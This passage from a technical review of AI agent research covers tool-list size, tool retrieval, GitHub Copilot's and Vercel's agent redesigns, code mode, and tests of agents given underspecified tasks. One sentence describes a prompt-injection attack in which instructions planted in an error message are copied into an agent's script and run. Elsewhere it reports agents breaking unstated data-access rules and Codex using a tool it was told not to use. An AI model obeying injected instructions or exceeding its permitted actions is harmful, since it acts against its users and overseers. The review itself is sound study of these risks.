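Longer tasks have more steps of this kind, and Kamiński and colleagues report that their retriever covered them less well. With eight tools, they give coverage of 82.7% for short tasks, 55.9% for medium and 50.2% for long. The exact figures are doubtful, because the three groups are equal in size and average 63%, but the paper reports overall coverage of 48%. The figures by task length may measure the share of needed tools on the list rather than the share of tasks with a complete list.

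### What distracts an agent

Agents called a tool on the wrong server about as often when the distractors were chosen for their similarity to the right tool as when they were random. The difference was 0.6 percentage points for both models tested. Before running the test, Kamiński and colleagues had predicted that similar distractors would increase these errors by at least 15 points compared with random ones. Success rates varied by a few points between types of distractor, in no consistent direction. In another test with five models, the researchers filled all the distractor slots with tools of the same name from other servers, and accuracy barely changed.

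The lists in these tests were short and always included the right tools, so the results don't show how agents cope with hundreds of similar ones. The harness also put the server's name in front of each tool's name, which makes it easier to tell apart two tools called "search".

A tool can also distract a model that never calls it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested six models on questions they could answer without any tool. The models answered 98.2% of the questions when they had no tool, and only 63.5% when one unnecessary tool was available. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in just 7.8% of trials. In most cases it neither used the tool nor answered the question, so testers who count only wrong tool calls will miss some of the harm from distraction. The effect depended heavily on the model and the subject, which makes it hard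 to predict for a particular agent.

### How firm the 8 and 20 points are

The 8-point loss from distraction is the less certain of the two numbers. It comes from one model, M3, because a prompt with 1,168 tool definitions is 10 to 30 times as long as the others and costs correspondingly more. Each success rate in the table also has a 95% confidence interval of about 8 points in either direction, so the true loss for M3 could be close to zero or twice as large.

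The evidence that missing tools lower scores is stronger, because the drop appeared in all four models. Kamiński and colleagues had also tested one of the models earlier on a different sample of 150 tasks, where it lost 20.6 points, compared with 23.3 in this test.

However, under this scoring, an agent that lacks a needed tool will almost certainly fail. The scorer gives credit only for the tools it recognises, and the recording contains no responses to calls that the original agent never made. A real agent without the right tool might find a substitute, such as a web browser in place of a dedicated stock-price tool. The 20 points may therefore overstate the loss that the same lists would cause in practice.

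A smaller problem is that the length of the curated list is unclear. The results describe it as about eight tools, but the main setup describes it as the needed tools plus eight distractors. If the second description is correct, the curated list was longer than the retrieved list of eight, and agents succeeded with it despite more distraction. The true drop in success caused by missing tools would then be slightly larger than 20 points.

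All the short lists came from one retriever, which searched once, using the original request. A better retriever would miss fewer tools. Kamiński and colleagues also tried a method that first picks servers and then tools, which did about as well as giving the agent 16 to 32 retrieved tools. The test left out the most capable closed models; its only Anthropic model was Haiku 4.5, from the company's smallest line.

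### Should the length of the list vary?

A fixed length of eight is wasteful for a request that needs one obvious tool and too short for a request that needs ten. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, propose choosing the length separately for each request. They use a measure called Bits-over-Random, which Repantis had introduced with other colleagues in *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026):

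Bits-over-Random = log₂(P_obs / P_rand).

P_obs is the share of requests for which the list contains the right tool, and P_rand is the share expected from a random list of the same length. If one of N tools is right, a random list of K tools contains it with probability K/N. With 370 tools, a list of five that always contains the right one scores log₂(370/5), or 6.2 bits. A list of 50 that always contains it scores 2.9 bits. Showing all 370 scores zero, because a random list of that length would always contain the right tool too.

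Repantis and colleagues used this measure to train a small program. A ranker first sorts the tools by how well they match the request. The program then goes down the ranking one tool at a time and decides whether to stop or add another. It gets a reward if the final list contains the right tool, and the reward is larger for a shorter list.

They tested the lists by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 pick one tool for each of 120 requests. The program's lists had 2.2 tools on average. When the right tool was on the list, Sonnet picked it 93.1% of the time, compared with 87.1% for a fixed list of five. This looks like a clear win for variable lists, but both figures leave out the requests for which the right tool was missing. Including them gives a different result:

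| List | Right tool missing | Right tool shown but not picked | Right tool picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | 35.0% | 0% | 65.0% |
| Variable, 2.2 on average | 23.1% | 5.2% | 71.7% |
| Five tools | 15.8% | 10.9% | 73.3% |

Compared with the list of five, the variable list halved the loss from distraction, but the added loss from missing tools was larger than that reduction. The overall difference of 1.6 points is two requests out of 120, so neither method is clearly better. Repantis and colleagues did not have Sonnet choose from longer lists, and a list of ten tools might have done better than both.

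Some of the errors attributed to distraction here may also come from the test itself. The 370 functions include near-duplicates such as "calc_area_triangle" and "calculate_triangle_area", but only one answer counts as correct, so some of Sonnet's picks that were marked wrong might have worked. Kamiński and colleagues accept any of the interchangeable tools they have identified, which may be one reason they found so little harm from look-alikes.

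The program's main fault is that it stops too early. When Repantis and colleagues gave it a better ranker, a fixed list of five tools contained the right one for 97.5% of requests, while the program's lists, which then averaged 1.4 tools, contained it for 85.0%. They acknowledge that their measure rewards selectivity over finding the right tool as often as possible. Shortening a list from five tools to two isn't worth missing the right tool more often, because three extra definitions take up little space.

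Varying the length of the list did help with difficult requests. In a different benchmark, the right tool for some requests ranked between sixth and twentieth, so a fixed list of five could never include it. The program that varied the length found it 16.7% of the time. Such a program should still leave tools out less readily.

### Letting the agent search again

Another approach is to let the agent ask for more tools during the task, as Anthropic's tool search does. If a tool is missing, the agent can look for it, so the task doesn't have to fail.

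Partee and colleagues tested a system of this kind, which Arcade sells. They gave agents multi-step office tasks in programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. The agents either saw a fixed list of 100 tools or could search the same 100. OpenAI's Codex completed 276 of 327 tasks with search and 273 with the fixed list. Anthropic's Claude Code completed 74 of 81 with search and 76 with the list. Search lowered the total cost by 13.6% and made no detectable difference to success. For these newer models, showing all 100 tools seems mainly to increase the cost.

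Codex's first search returned every tool the task needed in 93% of sessions, far above the 48% for eight retrieved tools in the test by Kamiński and colleagues. Finding the right tools among 100 is easier than among 1,168. Arcade had also trained its ranker specifically to match tasks with tools. The agent wrote its own search queries, so it could describe each step separately and receive five candidates for each. Most of the misses occurred because the agent did not ask for a tool it would need, and only one occurred because the ranker failed to find what the agent had asked for.

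*Plan or Retrieve First?* (2026) provides more direct evidence that describing the steps matters. It compares two ways of searching a catalogue of 46,984 tools. One searches with the user's request as written. In the other, a model first plans the task and describes the tools it would like to have, and the search looks for real tools that match. On simple requests, searching with the request found more of the needed tools in 63 cases and fewer in 33. On requests that call for several tools, planning first did better in 69 cases and worse in 30.

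In *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively*, Mazhar and Maekawa (2026) describe a system that searches for tools again whenever a new need comes up during the task. It also tries several candidate tools in separate branches and passes only the useful results to the main agent, so failed attempts don't clutter its prompt. With a catalogue of 1,897 tools, the system beat the strongest alternative by up to 14.4 percentage points on one benchmark. Repeated search and separate branches may both have contributed to this gain.

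Each search adds a pass through the loop, which sends the conversation to the model again. In tests by Partee and colleagues, Codex sessions with one search typically used 28% less input than sessions with the fixed list, but those with three searches used 32% more. On short lookups in catalogues of 8 to 37 tools, search increased input by 22%. The team estimates that a fixed list uses less input than search when there are fewer than about 25 to 28 tools.

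An agent can also keep searching for tools without finishing its task. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) describes an agent that could request more tools without limit. On some tasks it made up to 23 calls and used 900,000 tokens. The developers then had the agent retry in code mode, where the model writes a program that calls the tools, before requesting more tools. They also limited it to two such requests. With a catalogue of 2,000 tools, the success rate rose from 40% to 90%, but the test had only ten tasks.

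In the same small trial, the agent completed nine of the ten tasks whether the prompt listed 42 tools or 200. With 2,000 tools, the definitions did not fit in the model's context window, so the agent could not start.

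## Two products that cut their tool lists: GitHub Copilot and Vercel's data agent

GitHub and the web-hosting company Vercel both reported that an agent improved after they shortened its tool list, but they made very different changes. GitHub put most of its coding agent's tools into groups that stay closed until the agent opens them. Vercel deleted nearly all of its data agent's special-purpose tools and gave it a command line, which lets it do more than it could before.

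### How Copilot groups and pre-selects tools

GitHub Copilot is a coding agent that programmers use inside VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. It came with about 40 built-in tools, and MCP servers could bring the total into the hundreds, which is more than some models accept. In *How we're making GitHub Copilot smarter with fewer tools*, from November 2025, GitHub describes cutting the default list to 13. These cover basics such as reading and editing files, searching the code and running commands in a terminal. GitHub grouped the other built-in tools into four sets, for notebooks (documents that combine code with its results), web pages, the editor's workspace and testing.

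Each group appears in the agent's list as a single "virtual tool" with a summary of its tools. When the agent calls it, the harness adds the group's tools to the list.

Every user connects different MCP servers, so software has to group their tools automatically. GitHub first had a language model sort them. This was slow and expensive, and the model sometimes forgot tools or created too many groups. The replacement works in three steps:

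1. An embedding model converts each tool into a vector that represents its meaning.
2. Software groups tools whose vectors have a high cosine similarity, (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
3. A language model writes a summary of each group.

The agent still had to work out which group to open. In GitHub's example, a user asks Copilot to fix a bug and merge the fix into the development branch. The agent often opened the search tools, then the documentation tools, then the local version-control tools, and only then the group with the merge tool. Each wrong guess took another pass through the loop and prevented the model's provider from reusing its earlier processing of the prompt.

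GitHub therefore added pre-selection. Before the agent opens any group, software compares the vector of the user's request with the vectors of all the tools, including those inside groups, and adds the closest matches to the visible list. The merge tool is then available from the start, though it is easy to match because the request contains the word "merge". As with other retrievers, a tool is harder to find when the request doesn't mention the step that needs it.

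### What the shorter list gained

GitHub measured how often the right tool was already visible to the agent when it was needed. The figure was 94.5% with pre-selection, 87.5% when a language model chose the tools, and 69.0% with the fixed default list. *Solving MCP Tool Overload* (U, Peet and Kirschner, 2026), a draft article by members of the VS Code team, reports on what appears to be the same test. Across 200 scenarios, the right tool was visible in 138 with the default list and in 186 (93.0%) with pre-selection. The difference from GitHub's 94.5% is too small to affect the conclusion.

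These figures aren't directly comparable with the much lower 48% for eight retrieved tools in the test with 1,168 tools, because GitHub counted one tool at a time, while that test counted a list as complete only if it held every tool the task needed.

The shorter default list raised Copilot's success rate on coding benchmarks by 2 to 5 percentage points. GitHub tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on benchmarks that included SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. With the full list, the agent tended to ignore explicit instructions, use tools incorrectly and call tools it didn't need. GitHub did not publish the success rates themselves or the number of runs. For an agent that solves about 70% of 500 problems, a single run has a margin of error of about plus or minus 4 points, so a 2-point gain could be due to chance.

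A gain of this size is plausible, though. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, tested 14 models first with only the tools each request needed, then with unrelated tools added to bring the total to 128. Accuracy with ordinary tool calls fell by 2.3 points on average. The test used only 31 requests, but it suggests that unrelated tools usually reduce accuracy only slightly.

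In an A/B test, some users got the 13-tool list while others kept the old one. With the 13-tool list, responses started 190 milliseconds sooner and finished 400 milliseconds sooner on average.

Copilot's change avoids most of the problem of missing tools, because the agent can still open a group if it needs a tool inside. But this only works if the agent looks for the tool. U and colleagues report that the team hid the tool for viewing images and showed the model only its name. The model then failed benchmark tasks because it didn't look for the tool when it came across an image file. The team now keeps such tools visible at all times.

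By April 2026, according to the draft, VS Code kept about 30 tools visible, which accounted for nearly 88% of all calls. With most supported models, the agent finds the others by searching. In a session with more than 200 tools, this setup cut the starting prompt from about 18,800 tokens to 6,400. The command-line version of Copilot skips the search when there are fewer than about 30 tools, because the savings are too small.

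GitHub's stated purpose had also shifted towards reducing cost. In its April release notes, GitHub (2026) presented the change as a way to use fewer tokens "without changing agent behavior". Flores, in *VS Code Weekly*, connects the change to Copilot's switch to usage-based billing in June 2026.

### Vercel replaces 17 tools with two

Vercel's agent, d0, answers questions that employees ask in Slack about company data. It does this by writing and running a database query in SQL. To count the customers who upgraded last month, for example, it has to find out which table records upgrades, how that table connects to the customer table, and what the company counts as an upgrade.

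The old d0 had a separate tool for nearly every part of this work. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools* lists 17, including tools for searching the data catalogue, finding how tables connect, planning the analysis, checking the query's syntax and formatting the results. Vercel had also written code that selected which parts of the documentation the model would see.

The new d0 has two tools. One runs any command in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains the documentation files. The other runs SQL queries and was already among the 17. Vercel calls this "a single tool", but its published code lists both. The agent searches the files with standard commands such as `grep`, which finds lines containing given text, and then writes the query. Both versions ran on Claude Opus 4.5.

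| | 17 tools | 2 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Queries answered successfully | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Average tokens | about 102,000 | about 61,000 |
| Average steps | about 12 | about 7 |

Five queries are too few to establish a difference in success, though Vercel presents the first row as a rise from 80% to 100%. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would get all five queries right about a third of the time (0.8^5 = 0.33). The 95% confidence intervals, 28% to 99% for the old agent and 48% to 100% for the new one, overlap heavily.

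The two agents also answered the same five queries and differed on only one. If they were equally good, a single disagreement would favour the new agent half the time. The new agent would have to win six disagreements and lose none to reach the usual standard of statistical significance, which would take about 30 queries at this rate.

The gain in speed is more convincing because it is large. The old agent spent 724 seconds on the query it failed, while the new agent answered the same query in 141 seconds. If the reported averages cover all five queries, the other four took about 163 seconds each with the old tools and 62 with the new ones, so the improvement doesn't come only from the failed query. But the averages may not cover all five, because an average of 12 steps would mean about 60 steps in total, and Vercel reports 100 steps for the failed query alone.

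### Why two tools gave the agent more power

Each of the old tools did one thing that Vercel's engineers had planned for. A tool that looks up how two tables connect can't count how many files mention a term, so if the agent needed to do that, an engineer had to write another tool. A command line has one short definition in the prompt, but the agent can use it to search, sort, count, compare files and run small programs, in any combination. The agent could therefore do much more with 15 fewer tools.

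Vercel therefore removed restrictions from d0 when it removed tools. Its engineers had limited what the model could read because they expected it to get lost in the data. They now think these limits had become a liability with Opus 4.5. But they also deleted the old instructions and stopped filtering the documentation when they cut the tools, so the results don't show the effect of the shorter tool list alone.

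The sandbox made it reasonable to let the agent run any command. Vercel copies the documentation into it, so a command that deletes every file destroys only copies. This limits damage but doesn't by itself help the agent write a correct query. The SQL tool queries the company's actual data, which is outside the sandbox, but in a talk about d0, Vercel's head of data describes giving the agent a read-only view of the database.

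The documentation probably contributed more to the agent's success. Vercel already had files that define each business measure, explain how to calculate it and record how the tables connect. Many of the old tools had summarised these files for a model that could read them directly. Vercel says that the new design worked only because the files were consistent and clearly written, and that with poor documentation the agent would just produce bad queries faster.

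### Command line or SQL?

Vercel rebuilt d0 on the hypothesis that a command line, such as the widely used bash, might be all an agent needs. Ankur Goyal of Braintrust, which makes software for testing AI applications, tested the same idea on different data, and Vercel invited him to describe the test on its website. Goyal (2026), in *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, gave three agents the same questions about bug reports and proposed code changes from GitHub. Some questions were simple, such as how many open reports mention security. Others required the agent to connect records, such as finding bugs that someone later claimed to have fixed.

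| Agent's tools | Accuracy | Average tokens | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL queries on a database | 100% | 155,531 | $0.51 | 45 seconds |
| Command line on files | 52.7% | 1,062,031 | $3.34 | 401 seconds |
| Searching and reading files only | 63.0% | 1,275,871 | $3.89 | 126 seconds |

SQL suited the questions much better than the command line, even though the command line was the more powerful tool. A database can count matching records in one query, while the command-line agent had to build the same operation from text searches over 68,000 files. Goyal saw the agent write very sophisticated commands that still produced wrong answers.

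Some of the gap came from faults in the test. Commands that should have taken milliseconds hit a ten-second limit, and the agent had no description of how the files were organised. Adding one helped but did not close the gap. Goyal also corrected five questions whose expected answers were wrong or ambiguous, and fixed an error in how the data had been loaded. Goyal reports that the gap narrowed considerably after these repairs, so the first results make the command line look weaker than it was.

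The new d0 has both kinds of tool, so the comparison isn't evidence against it. The most similar agent in Goyal's comparison had a command line and a database. It ran SQL queries and then checked the results by searching the files, which made it consistently 100% accurate, while the agent with only SQL occasionally made mistakes in later runs. The checking roughly doubled the number of tokens. The overlap between the two tools was useful here because it gave the agent an independent way to check its work.

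### A controlled test of code mode

Neither company varied the number of tools and the agent's power separately. *Beyond Plain MCP*, by the independent researcher Abhishek Rai, comes much closer to doing so. It tests code mode, in which the agent writes a script to call the tools instead of calling them one at a time. Suppose the shop wants to know the total refunded on 30 orders. With ordinary calls, the agent looks up each order, and all 30 results go into its prompt. In code mode, it writes a short loop that looks up the orders and adds up the refunds, and only the total goes into the prompt.

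Rai built a simulated company with 42 tools on 12 MCP servers. In code mode, the agent's tool list held only two tools, one to search for the others and one to run scripts, but the scripts could call any of the 42. Separate trials used a router, a small model that picks the tools the agent will need. The router chose 2.6 tools on average and missed a needed one in only 3 of the 119 tasks. Rai preregistered the main comparisons and the analysis, fixing them before he ran the final test. He added the trials without return formats, shown in the last row below, after seeing the main results.

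The table gives the percentage of tasks that three small open-weight models completed.

| What the agent saw | Qwen3.8 | Gemma 4 | Nemotron 3 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 42 tools, ordinary calls | 85.7 | 86.6 | 36.1 |
| Router's short list, ordinary calls | 82.4 | 86.6 | 56.3 |
| Code mode, search for tools | 99.2 | 89.1 | 55.5 |
| Code mode, router's short list | 98.3 | 93.3 | 67.2 |
| Code mode, search, no return formats | 97.5 | 66.4 | 16.0 |

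Shortening the list without letting the models write scripts helped only Nemotron, the weakest of the three. Adding script-writing to the short list raised every model's success rate, by 15.9 percentage points for Qwen, 6.7 for Gemma and 10.9 for Nemotron. For Qwen and Gemma, then, being able to write scripts mattered more than the number of tools in the prompt.

Code mode also used 84% fewer tokens than the full list for Qwen, 70% fewer for Gemma and 90% fewer for Nemotron. The preregistered measure combines success with these costs:

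U = success − 0.01 × (tokens / 1,000) − 0.002 × seconds.

On this scale, 1,000 extra tokens cancel out one percentage point of success. Code mode beat the full list by 0.364 for Qwen and 0.861 for Nemotron. Saved tokens account for 0.222 of Qwen's gain and 0.671 of Nemotron's, so the advantage would be smaller for someone who cares less about token use. The 119 tasks came from only 21 templates. When the analysis accounts for this, the gains for Qwen and Nemotron remain statistically clear, but Gemma's gain of 0.118 does not.

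In the last row of the table, unlike in the other trials, the tool descriptions left out the return format, which is the type of data a tool returns and the names of its fields. Without it, Gemma and Nemotron did worse in code mode than they had with the full list and ordinary calls, though Qwen still did well. An agent that calls tools one at a time sees each result before deciding what to do with it, but one that writes a script has to decide in advance. If it guesses that a field is called "refund" when the real name is "amount_refunded", the script fails. Like d0, the weaker agents needed good documentation to use a more powerful tool.

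Rai wrote the return formats by hand and adjusted them on practice tasks, so descriptions from real servers may help less. The tools were simulated and responded instantly, and each model attempted each task once.

Patel and colleagues compared scripts with ordinary calls on a wider range of models. On 309 requests, 11 of the 14 models did at least as well with scripts. The other three, all from OpenAI, scored 20 to 27 percentage points lower with scripts, mostly because incorrectly written line breaks crashed them. Patel and colleagues attribute this to the models' age, but one of the three, GPT-5.4-mini, came out in March 2026, later than several models without the problem. The tools in the test only repeated their inputs, so it measured whether a model called the right tools correctly, not whether it finished a job.

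### Changing the number of tools while keeping the power

In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) varied the number of tools given to Claude Code and Codex while holding the agents' power nearly fixed. Each agent worked with its usual tools, then with a command line and a few tools for reading files, and then with a single tool that runs code. An agent that can run code can also read, search and edit files, so the shortest list made the work less convenient but removed almost no ability.

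The agents attempted 93 computing tasks and 100 bug fixes, three times each. In all four combinations of agent and task type, the success rate with the single tool was within 3 percentage points of the rate with the cheaper of the other two setups. The single tool lowered Claude Code's costs on computing tasks by 24.6% and Codex's on bug fixes by 19.9%. Claude Code's bug fixes cost 14.4% more, though that difference could be chance. Without its editing tool, Claude Code had to write a script for every change to a file, and it produced 40% more output.

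Codex has no setting that turns off its editing tool, so the researchers instructed it not to use the tool. In the bug-fixing runs they checked, Codex used the tool 4 times with the instruction and 344 times without. A test of this size could also miss a difference of 2 or 3 points, which is the low end of what GitHub reported for Copilot. But it rules out anything close to the drop in performance that occurs when a tool an agent needs is truly unavailable.

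Purpose-built tools used to matter more. Yang and colleagues point to SWE-agent, a coding agent from 2024 whose success rate was 10.7 percentage points higher with special editing tools than with a plain command line. A later agent from the same developers has only a command line and solves more than 74% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Better models seem to need fewer special tools, which fits Vercel's experience with Opus 4.5.

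The number of visible tools is therefore a poor guide to how restricted an agent is. An agent with a command line and broad permissions can do more damage than one with 40 tools that only read files. In April 2026, GitHub reduced the number of tool definitions Copilot loads, but it also made the agent more powerful by letting it read from and write to any terminal the user has open.

Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, found that code mode saves tokens and time but gives attackers many more ways to target an agent. In one of the 16 kinds of attack they identified, an attacker plants instructions in an error message. When the agent tries to repair its script, it writes those instructions into the next version and runs it.

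## What happens when task details are removed: the LHAW and Ambig-SWE experiments

A task specification defines what an agent should produce, while tool lists and permissions restrict how it works. Researchers have measured how much a clear specification helps by removing details from clear tasks and comparing the results. Agents fail much more often without the details. They can recover part of the lost performance by asking questions, but many ask too rarely or too late.

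### How LHAW removes details

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for turning clear tasks into incomplete ones. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, developed the method (short for Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows). It distinguishes four kinds of information.

| Kind | What the agent needs to know | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce and when it is finished | "Write the summary", without a length or an audience |
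| Constraint | Limits, thresholds and methods | "Book a reasonable flight", without a budget |
| Input | Which file, database or system to use | "Use the latest dataset", when there are several |
| Context | Background knowledge | "Send the report to the team", without saying which team |

The method has four steps:

1. A language model splits the task into small pieces of information and labels each with one of the four kinds.
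2. The model gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task would go if the agent got this detail wrong, and guessability is how easily the agent could work it out. The priority for removal is criticality × (1 − guessability).
3. The model rewrites the task without one or two of the high-priority pieces.
4. Agents attempt each new version several times, and the results determine how Pu and colleagues classify it.

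For example, the name of a file the agent has to create has a criticality of 1 and a guessability of 0, so its priority is 1. The name of a file the agent has to read may be just as critical, but the agent could find it by listing the folder's contents, so its guessability is 0.5 and its priority drops to 0.5.

A variant is outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if some attempts succeed but the results vary, and benign if every attempt succeeds. Pu and colleagues discard a variant if removing details has turned the task into a different but complete one. For example, if "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that lists everyone has completed the new task.

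In one original task, the agent must calculate each employee's total earnings for April from an attendance file and a list of salary rates, then create a payroll spreadsheet with columns for names and total earnings. The shortened version leaves out the instruction to calculate total earnings but still names both files and both columns. A careful agent should ask what to calculate. A person and many agents could probably guess the answer from the column heading, which is why the method tests each variant instead of relying on the scores.

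Pu and colleagues made 285 task variants from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests tool use on real MCP servers, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of programming problems.

### What agents lost and regained

The clearest results come from MCP-Atlas, where each of the 100 variants is based on a different task. Of the variants, 38 lack one piece of information and 62 lack two. Agents attempted them first without help and then with a tool for asking a simulated user, a language model that is given the full task and answers only from it. The table shows pass@3, the percentage of variants on which an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts.

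| Model | Full task | One piece removed | One removed, can ask | Two pieces removed | Two removed, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

Opus 4.5's score fell from 100% to 60.5% with one detail removed and to 38.7% with two. When it could ask the user questions, those scores rose by 13.2 and 41.9 percentage points, to 73.7% and 80.6%, so it did better on the tasks missing two details. Three of the other four models also did better on those tasks when they could ask. Pu and colleagues suggest that the user has more to contribute when more is missing. Larger omissions may also be easier to notice. But the two groups contain different tasks,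 and the 13.2-point gain is only five tasks out of 38, so the difference may partly be chance.

Asking questions helped Opus most on the outcome-critical variants, raising its success rate from 14% to 70%. The rate rose only from 73% to 77% on divergent variants and from 90% to 100% on benign ones.

Agents regained less on the other two benchmarks. Averaged over the models, success on TheAgentCompany fell from 66% to 30% and recovered to 37% when agents could ask questions. These tasks are hard for agents even with full instructions, so an answer from the user often wasn't enough. On SWE-Bench Pro, success fell from 91% to 73% and recovered to 79%. The drop may be smaller because agents can learn missing details from the code, but this set also had a smaller share of outcome-critical variants.

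### Asking too much and too little

The models differed more in how they asked questions than in how much they gained. The next table covers all 100 MCP-Atlas variants. Gain per question is the rise in the success rate, in percentage points, divided by the total number of questions. The last two columns show how often a language model judged that an agent had asked too much or too little.

| Model | Attempts with a question | Points gained | Gain per question | Asked too much | Asked too little |
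|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 32 | 0.07 | 38% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 32 | 0.17 | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 31 | 0.15 | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 26 | 0.16 | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21 | 0.15 | 8% | 31% |

GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 points, but Sonnet asked 186 questions and GPT-5.2 about 480. Even with more questions, GPT-5.2 didn't always ask about the right things, since the judge found that it had asked too little in 21% of cases. The true rates of asking too little are probably higher for every model, because the judge looked only at attempts with at least one question. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, asked nothing in half of its attempts.

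*ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, illustrates the difference between useful and poor questions with a request for code to "organize" a list. One model asked whether this meant sorting, and in which order. Another asked about the structure of the items and took three turns to get to the sort order. A third, CodeLlama-70B, asked nothing and sorted the list by ID in ascending order.

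Because questions interrupt the user, Pu and colleagues tested whether Sonnet 4.5 would change how often it asked depending on how its prompt described the user. When the prompt described a supervisor sitting in on the session, Sonnet asked 266 questions and its average progress through the tasks rose by 25.6 points. When it described a busy executive who should be disturbed only to prevent an error, Sonnet asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The 142 additional questions added 8.9 points, or about 0.06 each, less than half the average gain per question with the executive. Sonnet also asked more often when the missing detail was essential, so it was somewhat selective about what it asked.

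### Is a vague instruction worse than a missing one?

All 285 variants leave details out completely. In a separate comparison, Pu and colleagues also replaced details with vague or generic wording. In one original task, the agent has to colour a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue, with an exact colour code. After deletion, the instruction is only to change the colour. The vague version has "a specific shade of blue" instead, and the generic version has "an appropriate color".

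Gemini 3 Flash completed 29.6% of the variants with deletions, 27.5% of the generic ones and 19.2% of the vague ones. This is surprising, since "a specific shade of blue" contains more information than no colour at all. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads an agent to pick a file confidently, while a deletion makes the gap easier to notice. Gemini apparently had nobody to ask in these trials, though, so noticing a gap could have helped only by making it look harder for the answer. The trials also covered only one model and 13 original tasks.

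A larger and newer test, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. It used seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six with an ambiguous or missing goal, context or constraint. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, were tested in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. An agent succeeded if it finished the task and followed all the rules in the complete version. The table gives the success rates in percent. The rate for the complete version was 76.5%.

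| What is unclear | Ambiguous | Missing | Ambiguous, if questions were answered | Missing, if questions were answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0 | 12.5 | 31.6 | 36.6 |
| Context | 27.8 | 19.4 | 34.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraint | 33.7 | 0.0 | 36.8 | 3.2 |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so an agent that stopped to ask what to produce was counted as having failed. The last two columns are estimates of what would have changed if someone had answered. Huang and colleagues calculated them by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete version of the task.

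When an agent's questions are answered, a missing goal does less harm than an ambiguous one. This supports the idea that agents notice missing information more easily than vague wording, at least for goals. Missing context or constraints still do more harm than ambiguous ones. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that any question recovers all the missing information and that the agent then works as if it had known everything from the start.

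The zero for missing constraints is largely a result of the scoring. The researchers left out a rule, such as a ban on opening protected data, but still judged the agents by it. Agents finished 77.5% of these tasks and broke the unstated rule in nearly every run. They rarely asked about the rule because they had no reason to suspect it existed, and answers would have added only about 3 points. Users therefore need to state such rules in advance. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found another risk, which is that unclear targets often lead agents to act on the wrong thing.

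### How well the LHAW results apply to everyday requests

Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 have 100% success rates on the full MCP-Atlas tasks because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that each of these models had completed at least once in three attempts. Some of these successes were probably lucky. A model with a 50% chance of success per attempt passes this filter 87.5% of the time, but if it tried the same full task three more times, it would fail all three attempts 12.5% of the time. Part of the measured drop could therefore have occurred even if no details had been removed. Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were not used to choose the tasks, completed 87% and 93% of the full versions.

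Pu and colleagues also set the mix of variants at 50% outcome-critical, 30% divergent and 20% benign, and defined outcome-critical variants as ones on which agents fail. With this mix, Opus completed 47% of the tasks without asking. If everyday requests were 10% outcome-critical, 30% divergent and 60% benign, the same success rate on each type would give 77% overall. Nobody has measured the real mix, so the experiment shows that missing details can cause failure but not how often they do.

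Pass@3, by contrast, overstates how reliable incomplete requests are for someone who sends a request once and uses the result. It counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, which hides inconsistency between attempts.

Asking for missing details probably helped the agents more in these experiments than it would in normal use. Their instructions warned them that the task might lack critical information and told them to ask for it. A real user who forgot a detail wouldn't give this warning, and might take longer to answer than a simulated user.

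### Do agents notice what is missing? Ambig-SWE

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested what agents do without such a strong hint. They had GPT-4o briefly summarize each of the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, telling it to describe the general problem but leave out so much that a coding agent could not solve it. One summary describes a method failing on a certain type of input without naming the method. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked which method it was, the simulated user answered `Header.fromstring`.

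The main test required agents to ask questions. All six models fixed more bugs than with the summary alone, but fewer than with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report success rate, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

A second test gave agents either the full report or the summary and let them decide whether to ask questions. The neutral prompt told them to ask if anything was unclear, and the strong prompt told them that their success depended on having all the relevant details. The table shows how often each model failed to ask when given the summary and how often it asked unnecessarily when given the full report.

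| Model | Neutral: failed to ask | Neutral: asked unnecessarily | Strong: failed to ask | Strong: asked unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
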